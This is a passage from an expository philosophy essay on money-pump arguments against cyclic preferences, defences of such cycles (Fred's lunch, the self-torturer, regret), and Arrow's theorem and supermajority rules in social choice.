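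A rule that it is irrational to end up with anything worse than you could have had would condemn people with ordinary preferences. Suppose a trader keeps offering you more money, without end. You can stop whenever you like, but if you never stop, you have to give everything back and pay a fee. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later. Some critics use this case to argue that money pumps would make everyone irrational. Gustafsson replies that foresight still protects you from paying the fee. If you expected to accept every later offer, you would see that accepting the first one leads to a loss, and you would refuse it. Foresight therefore lets you avoid paying for what you already had, even though you still have to give up some possible gain.

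### Doing without backward induction

Dougherty avoids backward induction by making each offer worth accepting whatever happens with the others. In his example, Jones prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to strawberry, and strawberry to vanilla, and she has a pint of each. A trader makes her three offers, and she will get all three whatever she answers:

1. A pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a small fee
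2. A pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry
3. A pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate

What she ends up with depends on all three answers:

| Her answers to offers 2 and 3 | If she refuses offer 1 | If she accepts offer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate | 1 of each, less the fee |
| Accepts only offer 2 | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate | 2 chocolate, 1 strawberry, less the fee |
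| Accepts only offer 3 | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less the fee |
| Refuses both | 1 of each | 1 chocolate, 2 strawberry, less the fee |

In each row, if she accepts offer 1, she gives up a pint of vanilla and the fee for a pint of strawberry, which she prefers. Similar reasoning favours accepting the other two offers. So she accepts all three and ends with one pint of each, less the fee. If she had refused them all, she would have had the same ice cream and kept her money.

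This argument doesn't apply to Mr. S., because he can't hold three posts at once. Dougherty admits that it also doesn't apply to someone whose cycle disappears once she has two pints in the freezer. And it works only if Jones's answer to one offer doesn't affect her answers to the others. If accepting offer 1 would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, then she is choosing between the top right of the table and the bottom left, and she should refuse.

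Dougherty thinks it is enough to assume that the agent's preferences don't change and that she decides based on them alone. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because a choice she makes now could make her less rational later. She might even refuse an offer just because she would prefer to accept it.

The philosopher John Cantwell designed another pump that doesn't need backward induction. Mr. S. first picks which of three choices to face: A-minus or B, B-minus or C, or C-minus or A. (B-minus and C-minus are B and C with a fee.) Whichever he picks, he then takes the post with the fee, although he could have had the same post without the fee by picking differently. But if he started with A and ends with C-minus, he prefers his new post to his old one, and the department head may have lost by the deal. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore see no clear exploitation.

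In 2013 Gustafsson proposed dropping the sequence of offers. In his *synchronic* pump, Mr. S. chooses once among all three posts, and whichever he takes, he prefers another. Since there are no later offers, foresight and planning can't help him. Gustafsson concluded that the usual objections to money pumps are irrelevant, because a single choice is enough to reveal the fault in the preferences.

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, objects that preferences between pairs need not settle a choice among three. Mr. S. prefers C to A when those are the only two posts, but he might not when B is also available. In an example Levy borrows from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home when he could go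 mountaineering would seem cowardly. Visiting Rome seems cultured rather than cowardly, so he may happily go there when all three options are available.

Gustafsson argued that we can suppose Mr. S. has to take one of the posts. Levy answers that forcing him to choose doesn't tell us what he prefers when all three are on offer.

Maurice has a reason to see his options differently when there are three of them. Such a reason is harder to find for Mr. S., since each post has the same rank and salary whatever else is available. Still, Levy's objection shows an advantage of making offers in sequence. As Rabinowicz points out, the trader only ever asks for a choice between two things, so the pump works even on someone who has a good way of choosing from all three at once, provided he uses backward induction.

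### Pumping preferences that don't form a cycle

Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C can avoid the Upfront Money Pump. At the last offer she might trade A for C or keep A, so she can't be sure what refusing the earlier offers would lead to. Gustafsson shows that a trader can still exploit her by adding an offer of C-plus, which is C with a bonus so small that she still prefers B. The trader offers her A-minus, then B, then C-plus, then C, and she keeps A if she refuses all four.

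At the last offer she could choose either option. At the third she would take C-plus, since it is better than C and at least as good as A. At the second she would take B, which she prefers to C-plus. So at the first she pays, because she prefers A-minus to B. This argument also assumes that she can compare every pair of options, that adding a bonus to one of two tied options doesn't make it worse than the other, and that she avoids any choice that could turn out worse than the alternative but couldn't turn out better.

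This method fails on someone whose preferences include two ties. Suppose the coffee drinker with the sweet tooth stops worrying about her health. She still prefers three lumps of sugar to one, but she is now indifferent between one and two, and between two and three. If the trader adds a bonus to the cup with two lumps, she may prefer it to both of the others, and the reasoning behind the method no longer works.

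The trader could try to turn the agent's indifference into a preference by adding a small cost to one option, but this works only if she then prefers the other. Assuming that she will takes for granted part of what the argument is meant to prove. She might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and still be indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar.

Gustafsson's other method, which he first published in 2010, uses gambles. Here a die decides how many lumps the coffee drinker gets:

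| Gamble | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Second | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Third | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

Gustafsson relies on a *dominance* principle, under which she should prefer one gamble to another if it is at least as good however the die lands and better on at least one possible roll. On a 1 or 2, the first gamble gives her three lumps and the second gives her one. On any other roll, they are equally good, so she should prefer the first to the second. Likewise, she should prefer the second to the third because of what happens on a 5 or 6, and the third to the first because of what happens on a 3 or 4. Her preferences over the gambles are now cyclic, so the trader can use the Upfront Money Pump on her.

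This result is odd because, if the die is fair, all three gambles give her the same chance of each cup, so one might equally say that she should be indifferent among them. Someone who thinks her ties are reasonable could see this as a reason to reject the dominance principle.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, sees two problems with applying the principle but doesn't question the principle itself. One is that the probabilities that matter are the coffee drinker's own, whatever the trader says about the die. If she is certain that it won't land on 1 or 2, she no longer has a reason to prefer the first gamble to the second, and the cycle is broken. But the trader may still be able to exploit her. She still prefers the second gamble to the third and the third to the first, and if she ignores the rolls she thinks impossible, she is indifferent between the first and the second.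 The trader can exploit this pattern, which has one tie, with the four offers described above.

Mongin's other problem is that a person's preferences may depend on the event that decides the gamble. He imagines a climber who doesn't know how fit he will be in a year. If he is in excellent shape, Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso will all bore him equally, and if he is in poor shape, he will dread them all equally. He will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if he is moderately fit, and even then he will be indifferent between peaks of similar height. If his fitness decides which mountain he climbs, he has a strict preference in only one of the three cases, and no set of gambles will produce a cycle.

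Using a die or a roulette wheel instead does seem to help, though Mongin thinks it doesn't because the climber will still be unsure of his fitness however it lands. The trader can apply the dominance principle to the nine combinations of fitness and roll. In six of them, the climber is indifferent among all the peaks. In the other three, he is moderately fit, and the gambles compare just as they do for the coffee drinker. So the cycle returns, as long as the climber thinks he might be moderately fit whichever way the die lands.

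## Can an agent keep cyclic preferences and still be rational?

Mr. S. could refuse all three offers in the Upfront Money Pump and keep the full professorship. He pays only because he expects to take whatever he prefers at each later offer. The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a rational person could do better by adopting a plan and sticking to it. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit someone who chooses resolutely in this way, so the dispute is about whether sticking to the plan would be rational for Mr. S.

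### Sticking to a plan

Suppose Mr. S. plans to keep A and has already refused A-minus and B. The department head now offers him C, which he prefers to A. To count refusing C as rational, McClennen has to reject the premise that only the options still open to Mr. S. matter.

Mr. S. also has to decide which plan to adopt. Three plans would save him the fee, but each requires him to go against one of his preferences:

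| Plan | Where he goes against a preference |
|---|---|
| Refuse A-minus, then take B | First offer: he prefers A-minus to B |
| Refuse A-minus and B, then take C | Second offer: he prefers B to C |
| Refuse everything and keep A | Third offer: he prefers C to A |

Someone who ranked the posts A, B, C could keep A without any such conflict. Mr. S. protects his money through resolve, but he does so by ignoring part of the cycle.

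Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all as replies to the money pump. On the most direct account, Mr. S. refuses C while still preferring it. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because a person's preferences should already reflect everything he cares about, including any value he places on keeping to plans. A defender could answer that the plan has served Mr. S. well, since without it he would have paid the fee. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason at the first offer, but at the last offer Mr. S. is choosing between A and C, and he prefers C.

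McClennen's supporters needn't accept this reply, since it relies on the premise they deny. But then they have to say that Mr. S. should take the post he likes less even when the plan can no longer benefit him and nobody else is relying on it.

Perhaps the plan changes what he wants, so that once he has decided to keep A, he prefers it to the other posts. Gustafsson points out that this concedes the argument, because Mr. S. escapes only by giving up his cyclic preferences. For the same reason, Gustafsson isn't troubled that people in experiments don't let themselves be pumped over and over. If they stop because they have revised their preferences, they too have escaped by giving up the cyclic ones.

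Or perhaps the plan leaves him unable to take C. This is hard to believe, since people can usually break their plans. Odysseus couldn't steer towards the Sirens because his crew had tied him to the mast, but being tied up was an extra option that Mr. S. doesn't have. If he did, a high enough price would deter him from using it, and he would face the same three offers as before.

On a milder account, he follows his plan only as long as he doesn't prefer to leave it, which doesn't help here because he prefers C. On the remaining two accounts, a desire to be steadfast, or to avoid exploitation, outweighs his desire for C. Gustafsson says that a desire like this belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences, in which case "C" doesn't fully describe what he would get by breaking his plan. These two accounts therefore depend on how much detail he may include when describing the outcomes.

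### Steering clear of outcomes he would not have chosen

In 2017 the philosopher Arif Ahmed defended another policy, *self-regulation*. Under this policy, Mr. S. first asks which of the outcomes available at the start he would choose if he could pick directly among them. He then avoids, if he can, any step after which rationally permissible choices might lead to an outcome he would not have chosen.

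In the Upfront Money Pump, he could end up with A, A-minus, B or C. The uncovered-set rule excludes only A-minus, because A covers it. So he refuses to pay the $25 at the first offer and moves to post B at the second.

Gustafsson's main objection is that the case for paying still stands. At the first offer, Mr. S. knows that refusing will get him B, and he prefers A-minus to B. Ahmed answers that even if this shows self-regulation to be irrational, the people who practise it still avoid exploitation. That is true, but it doesn't show that they are rational. Ahmed also suggests that, taking his later choices as given, Mr. S. should choose a step whose outcome he would have chosen from everything available at the start. Gustafsson replies that this is practically the same policy as self-regulation, so it can't be used to defend self-regulation.

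Gustafsson also designed a pump that works on people who self-regulate. Suppose Mr. S. holds a ticket that will give him one of the three posts, depending on the roll of a die. The department head first offers to replace it with a ticket for the same posts, less one small fee. If Mr. S. refuses, the die decides his post, and he then gets one more offer:

| Die shows | He holds | He can swap it for |
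|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | C, less two fees |
| 3 or 4 | B | A, less two fees |
| 5 or 6 | C | B, less two fees |

If the fees are small enough, he will accept the swap whatever he rolls. Refusing the first offer therefore gives him an equal chance of each post, minus two fees, while accepting it gives him the same chances minus one fee. He would not have chosen either at the start, because he prefers his original ticket to both. Self-regulation requires him to avoid such outcomes only if he can. He can't, so accepting doesn't violate it. He prefers losing one fee to losing two, so he accepts the offer and pays for a ticket he could have kept for free.

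This assumes that he compares tickets by the chances they give him. He might instead compare them roll by roll. Whatever the die shows, he prefers the post he would get by swapping to the one on his original ticket, so he could say that refusing the first offer and then swapping suits him. But he would then prefer the same chances of the same three posts with two fees deducted. Gustafsson notes that the two ways of comparing the tickets conflict and counts this as further evidence against the preferences.

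### Describing the outcomes more finely

Mr. S. could also deny that his preferences favour paying. He prefers A-minus to B, but he may not prefer *A-minus when he could have kept A* to B. If the two versions of A-minus are different outcomes, he can refuse the first offer without going against any preference.

But anybody could use this defence. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022) defends some cycles but rejects this way of doing it. If we describe each option together with the one it is compared with, Mr. S. prefers A-compared-with-B to B-compared-with-A, B-compared-with-C to C-compared-with-B, and C-compared-with-A to A-compared-with-C. These are six different options in three separate pairs, so the preferences don't form a cycle. But transitivity doesn't apply to them either, because what he prefers in one pair has no bearing on the others. No choices he made between pairs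 of posts, however erratic, could then count as irrational.

Some limit is therefore needed. Gustafsson proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. For example, Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing, but not when he could be in Rome. It is reasonable for him to care about being a coward, so staying at home counts as a different outcome in each case, and his preferences don't have to form a cycle. It would not be reasonable for him to care merely that the alternative was different.

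The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which the past seems to matter in its own right. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin comes up for Abigail, and now the mother prefers to give the treat to her. Gustafsson explains this by fairness. The mother may reasonably care whether Abigail gets the treat fairly, so Abigail getting it fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes.

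Gustafsson does not think Mr. S. may care in the same way about having missed the chance to keep A. In the original pump, Mr. S. holds B when the department head offers him A-minus, and he can no longer get A. Minding its loss would be like sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Nor does he have reason to care about an old plan for its own sake.

This is harder to accept for the Upfront Money Pump, where Mr. S. still has A when he pays. Gustafsson answers that Mr. S. knows he would later trade A away, so he should already think of it as lost. But his payment looked foolish because he could have kept A for free. It seems odd to criticize him for missing that chance while telling him it would be irrational to mind missing it.

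Gustafsson can reply that paying is a reasonable choice for someone with these preferences, and that the preferences are at fault because they stop that person from keeping A. This reply is consistent, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that people may reasonably hate being exploited, and who can think so without allowing unlimited redescription. Gustafsson's principle depends on a prior view about what people may rationally care about, and he admits that this departs from purely formal decision theory, which sets no such limits.

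### What if nobody ever runs the pump?

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has objected that a person may reasonably think she is unlikely ever to meet anyone like the department head. Gustafsson answers that rationality shouldn't be a matter of luck. Philosophers have a similar debate about moral luck, over whether a driver who hits a child is more to blame than an equally careless driver who meets nobody.

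If we reject this answer, we could call one person with Mr. S.'s preferences irrational and another rational, even though they think exactly alike, just because only the first meets the department head. We would also have to ask how likely exploitation is, how much it would cost, and what benefits the cycle brings, since cyclic preferences can also have good effects, as the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out. Gustafsson can set these benefits aside because his argument is about rationality rather than usefulness, but if the likelihood of meeting a trader matters, the benefits do too.

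Other requirements would also lose support. Gustafsson uses the same premise to argue for completeness, transitivity, and the rest of *expected utility theory*, on which a rational person ranks gambles by the average utility of their results, weighted by probability. Without the premise, these arguments would be only practical advice for people who expect to meet traders. The complaint that cycles make choice arbitrary would survive, because it doesn't depend on exploitation by a trader.

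Still, it is a strong premise that being exploitable in one contrived situation makes a set of preferences irrational in every situation. The premise is most plausible if the money pump merely exposes a fault the preferences already had. But then we should be able to describe that fault without mentioning the pump, and the obvious candidate is that the preferences can't guide a choice among all three options.

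### Reasonable rules that produce cycles

Some writers think that certain cycles are sensible. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel and the philosopher Avishai Margalit collected examples in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988) and traced them to fair rules, convenient rules and competitive situations.

Majority voting is their example of a fair rule. A benevolent dictator might use it to choose what his subjects would have chosen, and so take on any cycle in their majority preferences. A person choosing only for herself might use it too. If she knows nothing about computers, she could consult three magazines and find that most of them rate model A above B, most rate B above C, and most rate C above A. But she has no view of her own about the models, so it seems more accurate to say that her evidence conflicts than that her preferences are cyclic.

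Convenient rules help people compare options that differ in several ways. In a study from 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

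All 17 students who chose in a cycle preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. From each pair, they chose the candidate who was better on two of the three qualities, as Thoma did with her flats. The other 45 ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them by intelligence alone.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that with 12 options, a rule that prefers one option to another when it is better on 11 of 12 equally important qualities can produce a cycle. This can happen even though a majority that large would seem enough to make one option better than the other.

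A different rule gives more weight to what two options have in common. Suppose a teacher is awarding a scholarship, and each candidate has marks in only two of three subjects:

| Student | English | Maths | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | none |
| Y | B | none | A |
| Z | none | A | B |

If the teacher compares each pair mainly on the subject both students took, X beats Y in English, Y beats Z in history, and Z beats X in maths. A 1974 experiment found that people give extra weight to shared qualities.

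Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare such rules to rounding in arithmetic, which saves effort but sometimes gives the wrong answer. Whether to use the rules depends on whether the effort saved is worth the mistakes. This defends the rules well but does little to defend cyclic preferences, since on this view the teacher may have a consistent ranking that more careful thought would reveal. If someone tried to exploit the cycle, the sensible response would be to stop using the rule.

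### Races, pies and regret

Bar-Hillel and Margalit's best example involves runners, here with numbers adapted from the statistician Colin Blyth. Runner A always finishes in 63 seconds. Runner B takes 64 seconds on 60 per cent of days and 61 on the rest. Runner C takes 65 seconds on 40 per cent of days and 62 on the rest. B's times don't depend on C's.

- A beats B whenever B takes 64 seconds, which is 60 per cent of the time.
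- C beats A whenever C takes 62 seconds, which is also 60 per cent of the time.
- B beats C on B's fast days, and also when both are slow. That makes 40 per cent plus 60 per cent of 40 per cent, or 64 per cent in all.

If runner A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A in two-runner races, someone who wins a fixed prize for backing the winner should back A against B, B against C, and C against A.

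A trader can't make money from this. Suppose the gambler has backed A against B. An offer to switch the bet to C is worthless, because C isn't running. If the trader also offers to change the race, the gambler may pay to back B against C, the bet with the best odds, but will then refuse to pay for any other bet.

The gambler's preferences never formed a cycle. Backing A against B gives a 60 per cent chance of winning, and backing A against C gives only 40 per cent, so these are different bets. Once we describe the bets properly, we can rank them by their chances of winning. Gustafsson's principle permits this description, since anyone who wants the prize may prefer the better chance. Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree that the gambler's preferences are well ordered. They suggest more generally that choices may sometimes form a cycle while preferences never do, but they offer no way to identify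 a person's preferences independently of her choices.

Blyth thought the same reasoning could apply to pies. If apple pie is usually tastier than blueberry, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple, it could be reasonable to choose accordingly. Bar-Hillel and Margalit find this less convincing, because most people care more about getting a delicious pie than about getting the best one available. They think the reasoning would make sense for someone who cared only about whether the chosen pie was tastier than the alternative.

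Regret is a more realistic case. Consider three gambles that depend on one roll of a fair die:

| Gamble | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

All three gambles give the same chance of each prize. But suppose the gambler compares what she wins with what she would have won by choosing differently, and would accept one chance of being $200 behind in return for two chances of being $100 ahead. She then prefers A to B, because A pays $100 more on four of the six numbers. She prefers B to C, and C to A, for the same reason.

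Bar-Hillel and Margalit think that a trader can't exploit cycles based on regret, for much the same reason as in the races. Winning $100 after turning down $300 feels worse than winning $100 after turning down $200, so these are different outcomes. This defence depends on its being rational to mind what you turned down. If it is, the cycle disappears once we describe the outcomes properly. Otherwise, by Gustafsson's principle, the two wins are the same outcome and the preferences really are cyclic. Bar-Hillel and Margalit themselves observe that someone who learned to care less about regret might end up with more money.

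### The self-torturer

The cyclic preferences of Warren Quinn's patient, the self-torturer, are harder to explain away. Each increase in the electric current earns him money and feels no different, yet he would rather be at setting 0 with no money than at setting 1000 with all of it. His options are the same whatever he compares them with, and he has no competitor to beat. Describing the options in more detail doesn't obviously break the cycle.

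Careful measurement might give the patient some reason to count the extra pain. Like the coffee drinker with her cups, he may be able to tell settings 500 and 501 apart by comparing each with a third. If the harms of the small steps also added up to the harm of going from 0 to 1000, at least one step would hurt him by more than the money was worth, and he would have no reason to take it. The argument for the cycle holds only if pain that matters a great deal in total can be made up of steps that are each worth taking. Baumann notes that the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve and the economist Ken Binmore followed up on Quinn's case and disagree with this kind of argument against transitivity.

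Quinn recommended that the patient choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. This is resolute choice, so it faces Gustafsson's objections. When the patient reaches his stopping point, he still prefers the next setting but has to refuse it.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou thinks the patient's preferences may be cyclic without being irrational. People compare options with each other, but they also judge options to be excellent, acceptable or terrible. The patient may prefer each setting to the one below and still see that the low settings are fine and the highest are terrible. On Andreou's account, it is irrational for him to end up with something terrible when he could have had something good. But rationality doesn't determine exactly where he should stop, because no single step takes him clearly from one category to the next.

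This gives him sensible guidance without asking him to change his preferences. It also explains what is wrong with ending up at 1000 better than the fact that he prefers some other setting, since that is true wherever he stops. Andreou has also objected to money-pump arguments that rely on a general ban on making choices that lead to something you like less than an alternative. People who defend cyclic preferences already reject that ban, so the argument would add nothing to the case against them. Gustafsson's premise avoids this objection because it forbids only paying for something you could have kept for free.

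But Andreou's standard doesn't obviously protect the patient from Gustafsson's pump. Paying the doctor a small fee to stay at 0 still leaves him with a good outcome, and a better one than ending up at 1000. To keep his money, he would need another reason to refuse the later offers, such as a commitment to stay among the low settings.

### Fred's lunch

Baumann argues that three ordinary options are enough for a reasonable cycle. Fred is choosing between pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 and saltimbocca (an Italian veal dish) for $6. He prefers the spaghetti to the pizza because it is much better and costs only $2 more. He prefers the saltimbocca to the spaghetti for the same reason. But a difference of $4 matters to him, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca.

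Baumann illustrates this with numbers for how much each difference counts:

| Fred moves from | Change in food | Change in price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every move is an improvement, so Fred could go round for ever. He notices the $2 and gives it some weight, but far less than half the weight he gives $4. Baumann thinks this kind of cycle can be reasonable when options differ in more than one respect and at least one of the differences matters disproportionately more as it grows. If Fred cared only about taste and still preferred a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana, Baumann would call him irrational.

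Baumann adds that a reasonable cycle can't include both good and bad options. Otherwise Fred might prefer a good option to a neutral one, and the neutral one to a bad one, yet prefer the bad option to the good one.

Critics might tell Fred to score each lunch separately and choose the highest. Baumann replies that no such scores exist, because how much we want something always depends on what we compare it with. Even if this is true, the way Fred weighs the cost still needs an explanation. Going from pizza to saltimbocca costs him $4 whether he does it in one step or two. On Baumann's figures, the single step bothers him about 400 times as much as the two smaller steps combined. The figures are only illustrative, but any cycle of this kind requires a difference between the two reactions. Fred could reasonably ask which one reflects how much he cares about the $4.

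Fred's preferences, unlike the gambler's, remain cyclic when the options are described carefully, because a $2 slice of pizza is the same lunch whatever else is on offer. A trader can therefore use the Upfront Money Pump on him. If Fred holds a voucher for a $6 saltimbocca, he will pay a cent to keep it, because he knows that he would otherwise trade it for the spaghetti.

One of Baumann's replies to the money pump is that a rational person would refuse to trade once she saw what was happening, and if she couldn't see it coming, she was only unlucky. This reply works against the department head's original offers, but in the Upfront Money Pump Fred pays *because* he sees what is coming. Baumann also objects that the argument begs the question by assuming that people can always avoid cyclic preferences. But none of Gustafsson's six premises mentions transitivity, and Fred could surely learn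 to think about $2 and $4 more consistently.

Another reply is that many philosophers accept ties that violate transitivity, even though money pumps threaten those preferences too. Gustafsson would agree that they do, and would reject such ties along with cyclic preferences.

Finally, Baumann allows that the money pump might work. In that case, he says, Fred would be irrational in some sense but not to blame, because he was only following preferences he had good independent reasons to hold. Baumann's defence of the cycle therefore depends on those reasons. If Fred has no good reason to treat $4 as so much more than twice $2, he can't excuse the wasted cent by pointing to how he feels about prices.

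## Why do groups of consistent people form cycles?

Fred could get rid of his cycle by thinking more consistently about $2 and $4. That wouldn't help the committee of three, because each member already has a consistent ranking and the cycle appears only when they vote. Any replacement for majority voting would have limits too. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings meets all five of a set of conditions that each look modest.

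### Arrow's theorem

Suppose n people each rank the same options, with ties allowed. Write x Rᵢ y if person i finds x at least as good as y, and x Pᵢ y if she strictly prefers x. A *profile* is a list of everyone's rankings, (R₁, …, Rₙ). A rule for combining them turns each profile into a group preference R, with strict part P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions in essentially this form:

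| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have | R exists for every profile of complete, transitive rankings |
| Ordering | The group's preference is itself a ranking, perhaps with ties | R is complete and transitive |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's preference between x and y depends only on how each person compares those two | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ* agree on x and y for every i, then R and R* agree on x and y |
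| Non-dictatorship | There is nobody whose strict preferences the group always shares | No i is such that x Pᵢ y implies x P y for all x, y and all profiles |

Majority voting meets every condition except ordering. Independence is the least obvious of the five. In the American presidential election of 2000, for example, it means that the voters' collective preference between Bush and Gore can't depend on where they ranked Ralph Nader. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that Nader was on the ballot, so he wasn't irrelevant. Many familiar voting methods violate independence, so the theorem doesn't rule them out.

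If a rule can compare every pair of options but violates ordering, then for some x, y and z, the group finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, but not x at least as good as z. Because the rule compares every pair, the group must then strictly prefer z to x. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, count this as a cycle because at least one of its preferences is strict. On that definition, every non-dictatorial rule that meets the other conditions produces cycles on some profiles. But some of these cycles contain ties, so we can ask whether a group could do better by tolerating those and avoiding only cycles in which every preference is strict.

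### How one person ends up with all the power

The proof uses an idea of Arrow's, which *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* (2020) develops into a formal logic. A coalition is *decisive* if, for any options x and y, the group prefers x to y whenever all the coalition's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. By weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive. The proof shows that smaller and smaller coalitions must also be decisive, down to a single person.

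First, a coalition that gets its way on one pair of options gets its way on every pair. Suppose a coalition that prefers x to y gets its way even when everyone else disagrees. Let its members rank x above y and y above z, and let everyone else rank y above both x and z. The group then prefers x to y because the coalition does, and y to z because everyone does. By transitivity, it prefers x to z. This holds however the outsiders rank x against z, and by independence, the group's preference between x and z doesn't depend on where anyone ranks y. So the coalition gets its way on x and z too, whatever the outsiders want. Similar steps extend its power to all the other pairs.

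Next, a decisive coalition with two or more members always contains a smaller one. Suppose members 1 and 3 of the committee are jointly decisive. Member 1 ranks the options B, C, A, member 3 ranks them A, B, C, and member 2 ranks them C, A, B. Since members 1 and 3 both prefer B to C, so does the committee. It also has to compare A and B:

- If it prefers B to A, it sides with member 1 against the other two.
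- If it doesn't, it finds A at least as good as B. Since it prefers B to C, transitivity requires it to prefer A to C, which only member 3 does.

Either way, one member has won against the other two on one pair. It follows that this member decides every pair, which makes him or her a dictator. In a larger group, we split the decisive coalition into two parts, give each part one of these rankings, and give the outsiders the remaining one. One of the parts is then decisive, and we can split it again.

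These rankings produce the majority cycle. Any rule that gives a group ranking has to break the cycle by adopting a minority's preference between two of the options. Independence then requires the rule to adopt the same people's preference whenever the group splits the same way over that pair.

### Allowing ties that aren't transitive

The last step of the proof relied on transitivity even though A and B might be tied. If only strict preferences have to be transitive, the committee could prefer B to C and treat A as tied with both, and neither member would gain any power.

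The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that this relaxation doesn't achieve much. If a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, power passes to an *oligarchy*, a set of people M with two kinds of power:

- If x Pᵢ y for every i in M, then x P y. When the oligarchs agree, they get their way.
- If x Pᵢ y for any i in M, then x R y. Each oligarch can stop the group from preferring y to x.

The committee's rankings also show why this happens. Suppose members 2 and 3 are jointly decisive, and so are members 1 and 3. The first pair makes the committee prefer A to B, and the second makes it prefer B to C. The committee must then prefer A to C, although only member 3 does. So when two decisive coalitions overlap, the members they share also form a decisive coalition. Repeating this step leaves a smallest decisive coalition, whose members are the oligarchs. Majority voting can't meet even this weaker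 requirement, because any two members are decisive, so by the same argument each of the three would be a dictator, which is impossible.

If an oligarchy includes everyone, the group prefers one option to another only if nobody objects, so our committee treats A, B and C as tied. A smaller oligarchy leaves fewer ties, but outsiders can affect the result only when at least one oligarch is indifferent between the two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not consider this a promising way around Arrow's theorem, and that seems right.

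### How large a majority prevents cycles?

Acyclicity is weaker still. It lets the group prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, as long as it doesn't prefer C to A. A group can meet this requirement without oligarchs if it demands large enough majorities.

Suppose n voters have strict, transitive rankings of m options, and the group prefers one option to another only if at least q voters do. A cycle of k options contains k pairwise wins, so it requires at least kq votes. But each voter can support at most k − 1 of those wins, since supporting all of them would make her own preferences cyclic. The voters can therefore supply at most n(k − 1) votes in total, so a cycle is possible only if kq ≤ n(k − 1), or q ≤ n(k − 1)/k. This limit is highest when the cycle includes every option, so cycles are impossible if a win requires more than n(m − 1)/m votes.

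With three options, a win must take more than two-thirds of the votes. Exactly two-thirds is not enough, as our committee shows, because each win in its cycle has two votes out of three. The required majority grows with the number of options:

| Options | Share needed to win | Votes needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2/3 | 67 |
| 4 | More than 3/4 | 76 |
| 5 | More than 4/5 | 81 |
| 10 | More than 9/10 | 91 |
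| 100 | More than 99/100 | 100 |

The drawback is that the group leaves many pairs of options undecided. With three options and 100 voters, a 60–40 split is not enough for the group to prefer one option to another. A committee of three would need unanimity, so ours would have no preference between any two of its options.

Even when the rule picks out an option, a large majority may prefer another. Suppose 34 voters rank the options A, B, C, 33 rank them B, C, A, and 33 rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 67 votes to 33, and B beats C by the same margin. C gets 66 votes to A's 34, one short of the 67 it needs to win. The group has no cycle and can choose A, since it prefers nothing to A, but nearly two-thirds of its members would rather have C.

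When a group is undecided between two options, it often keeps the status quo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that this treats the options unequally. That can be justified, as when a jury presumes the defendant innocent.

### Why avoiding cycles usually gives someone a veto

If the number of options m equals the number of voters n, the threshold n(m − 1)/m equals n − 1. An option then needs all n votes to win, so every voter has a veto.

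Other voting rules can also produce cycles. Suppose a rule treats all options alike and nobody has a veto. Then for each of the n members, some coalition without that member can win any pairwise vote. No one belongs to all n of these coalitions. We can therefore arrange n options in a circle and let each coalition win one of the votes between neighbouring options. No voter has to hold cyclic preferences for this to happen. So a rule that treats all options alike must give someone a veto if it is to avoid cycles however many options there are. The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura published the general result in 1979, showing that cycles are impossible exactly when there are fewer options than the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member in common.

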